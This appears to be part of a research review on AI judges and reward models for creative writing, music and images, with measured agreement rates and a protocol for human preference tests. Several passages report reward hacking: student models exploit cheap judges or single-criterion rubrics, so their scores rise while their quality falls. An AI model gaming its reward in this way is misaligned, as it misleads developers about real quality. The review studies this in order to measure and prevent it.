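Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rewarding Creativity*. They tested AI judges on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Their reasoning model agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

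The difference may lie in how the judges learned to reason. Fein and colleagues' model imitated explanations by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues' model reached 63.1% after imitating explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then added five points. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues' judge learned its criteria by imitation and still beat Fein and colleagues' best result. Among ready-made models, Ying and colleagues found practically no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy, though the judges they tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

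Whether 68.3% is good depends on how often a second screenwriter would agree with the first. If the second agreed 70% of the time, Li and colleagues' judge would predict the first's judgments nearly as well as the second screenwriter would.

### Better judges, better stories

Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a story model with 72 billion parameters. People compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

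| Opponent | Trained model preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Model trained with the Bradley–Terry judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second opponent also used a simpler training procedure. When Li and colleagues changed only the judge, people still preferred the model trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time. Training with a judge that disagrees with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs can therefore still improve a model enough for people to notice, as one would expect if many of the judge's errors are random.

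Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more from each expert judgment by using written criticism. A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the expert, and the student was the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which wrote stories of about 1,000 words. For most of the training, a copy of the student judged the stories in place of Opus. They periodically collected new criticism from Opus to improve this judge.

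Training directly on Opus's scores for every story raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods achieved.

| How the cheap judge learned from Opus | Opus gradings needed | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Grading instructions based on the criticism | About one-fiftieth | Up to 35% |
| Training on a modest number of full gradings | As few as one-twentieth | About 80% |
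| Training on many full gradings | About a third | 100% |

A cheap judge trained only on the scores was much easier to exploit. Within 200 steps of each update, Opus judged the student's stories to be getting worse, while the cheap judge's scores kept rising. Criticism without scores worked as well as a similar number of full gradings.

This suggests asking human critics for comments as well as marks. People's comments may be less useful than Opus's, though, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't notice they were explaining a choice they hadn't made. Opus also both set the target and measured the result, so the 39 points show that the student learned to write stories that Opus judges to be better, but not that people would enjoy them more.

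### One criterion at a time

A rubric can replace the expert, but a model soon learns to exploit it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on single criteria, such as whether the plot is coherent. Its stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

The method therefore introduces a new criterion every 100 steps. For each prompt, the model writes several stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on each criterion introduced so far. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with half the weight on the newest criterion. The method needs no human labels because it relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one.

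The researchers trained versions of the model with and without each change to see which ones helped. They measured how often GPT-5.2 preferred each version's stories to the original model's.

| | Judge scores each story | Judge compares stories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| One criterion added at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them, which fits Bradley's argument for paired comparisons. Adding criteria gradually helped less here, but it also kept the model's output more varied.

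Three annotators with professional experience of creative writing confirmed the improvement. Each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order, without knowing which model had written which story. They preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time and showed no significant preference for longer stories. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs (kappa = 0.55).

In blind comparisons, people preferred the model's output more often after training, but the model had started from a low level. The trained model still won only 40% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 against a larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, and 28% against one with 14 billion. Before training, it had won 12% and 2%.

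### Learning from books instead of judges

The strongest result against human writers used no preference labels. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author.

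The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of human and AI passages. No writer judged their own passages. Three writers and about 20 general readers saw each pair, in random order and without knowing who had written which passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | AI given instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
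|---|---|---|
| Writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| Writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. It describes the ratio for the first figure, 0.13, as an "eight-fold" preference for human writing. These ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so each is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which means the writers chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI one.

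The two columns aren't a perfect before-and-after comparison, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The writers' 58% is also uncertain, since the paper's confidence interval corresponds to a range of 52% to 63%. Still, the change from 27% is far too large to be noise.

General readers clearly preferred the AI passages on average, although they hardly agreed with each other about individual pairs.

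Training on books still depends on human judgment, because critics, prize juries and the researchers decided which authors were worth imitating. But an author's complete works contain far more information about good prose than a list of winning passages. Training on novels also doesn't need a reward model, so the language model has none to exploit. The method is limited because it teaches a model to write like an existing author.

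### Music and images

The evidence for music is mostly about predicting preferences. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of AI-made tracks and rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. Three annotators then relabelled the 500 test pairs and matched the original labels 75.2% of the time on musical quality and 75.0% on how well the track followed the prompt.

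Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggle to exceed 80% agreement with people, but 80% may be close to the best possible score. The second annotators reached only 75%, which puts the noise ceiling between 75% and about 85%. The paper nevertheless presents the models' difficulty in exceeding 80% as a significant weakness.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a small music reward model on about 17,500 pairs from four sources. It picked the preferred track in 70.9% of test pairs, but its accuracy varied widely by source. It was 91% on pairs of songs whose average ratings from professional musicians differed by at least half a point, and 67% on the largest source. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) supplied that largest source, with some 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people. Removing close pairs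 probably explains much of the gap, as it would in fiction.

The reward model predicted votes on pairs from a public voting site about as well as two of the researchers did. But the researchers judged only 30 of the pairs, so the comparison is rough.

When Kim and colleagues used the reward model to select music or train music generators, the music scored higher. But one generator's output became less like real music and matched the prompts less well. The researchers collected no new human judgments, so the higher scores don't show that listeners liked the results more.

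Developers of image models can choose from several preference models, including PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3. According to *Naïve PAINE* (2026), each learns from people's rankings to give a prompt and an image a single score. The rankings often come from enthusiasts. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes two of the main datasets. One has more than 500,000 examples from web users who compared images made from their own prompts, and the other has about 25,000 choices by members of an image-generation community on Discord.

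A model can learn to do better on one of these scorers without making images that people like more. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) therefore checks whether images selected with one scorer also do better on the others. This check can reveal a quirk of a single scorer, but not a bias that enthusiasts share.

People can agree well about images when one is clearly better. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) collected three human verdicts on each of 160 pairs of images, which were rendered from texts by different language models. All three verdicts agreed on 73.8% of pairs, and kappa was 0.69. But when a pair had a clear favourite, that image came from the model with the better text score 97% of the time, so much of the agreement probably reflects large differences between the models.

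### What repeating an AI judge can show

AI judges can easily grade the same work many times, and some are quite consistent. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. On the olive oil panels' 10-point scale, that would give a precision number of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, well within the limit of 2.0. But an oil taster's scores must also be close to the panel median, and Ye and Benton had no panel of human readers with which to compare Opus.

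Averaging an AI judge's repeated grades removes only the random part of its error. If its grades correlate at 0.8 with its own repeats and at 0.5 with the average opinion of readers, averaging any number of repeats would raise the second correlation to at most 0.5/√0.8, or about 0.56.

Judging the same stories repeatedly also doesn't replace judging new ones. In one test, Motwani and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge each of 40 pairs seven times. If its verdict on each pair never changed, the 280 verdicts would contain no more information than 40, and a win rate of 74% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, instead of 2.6 with 280 separate pairs.

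An AI judge that works for one purpose can also fail at another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted Reddit's votes 73% of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting which of the new AI stories people preferred. Results can also depend on whether the judge compares stories or scores them one by one. In another of Motwani and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons, but gave them slightly lower marks than the original model's when it scored each story separately.

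An AI judge can match people's overall preference between two models and still disagree with them on many individual pairs of stories. If people and the AI judge each prefer the new model 70% of the time but choose independently, they will agree on only 58% of pairs. Developers should therefore compare the AI judge's verdicts with people's pair by pair, on stories from the model they are training, and repeat the check as the model changes.

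### How to test a trained model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a newly trained story model to the previous version. A sound test could have 60 readers each judge 20 pairs of stories over several days, so that no one reads dozens of similar ones in one sitting.

1. The developer fixes the prompts in advance and uses each model's first draft. Nobody tells the readers which model wrote which story, and a program randomises the order of the pairs and the position of the stories within each pair.
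2. Fifteen of each reader's pairs go to nobody else, which makes 900 different pairs. The other five come from a common set of 20, so that about 15 people read each of those.
3. Readers say whether the better story is slightly or much better, or that they have no preference. A model that wins 60% of the time by a little is a different achievement from one that wins 60% of the time by a lot.
4. Each reader gets two of the pairs again later in the test, unannounced and with the positions swapped. Someone who always picks the story on the left will contradict herself both times.
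5. A month later, readers judge their five common pairs again, when they are less likely to remember their first answers.

The number of readers matters as much as the number of verdicts. Suppose the new model's true win rate averages 60% across readers, with a standard deviation of 10 points from reader to reader. With 60 readers, the measured win rate on the 900 separate pairs has a standard error of about 2 points. If three readers judged the same 900 pairs between them, the standard error would be about 6 points, because the result would depend heavily on which three the developer happened to hire.

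Retesting readers and giving different readers the same pairs lets a developer separate shared taste, private taste and noise. Suppose readers with a preference repeat their choice 80% of the time after a month, while two different readers agree 62% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.60 and 0.24. Shared taste, including any shared bias, then accounts for 24% of the variance in choices. Private taste accounts for 36%, the difference between the two figures, and noise for the remaining 40%. A developer who gets these results should consider training different versions for different readers.

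The developer can also add a few pairs that test the readers. A botched story paired with a competent one shows how often they choose wrongly. A story paired with a padded copy of itself shows whether they reward length for its own sake. If most readers choose the padded copy, the developer should be suspicious of any win by a model that writes longer stories.

Finally, the test needs a second point of comparison, such as a leading model or a professional writer. Beating the previous version shows that training helped, but the stories may still be worse than what readers could get elsewhere.
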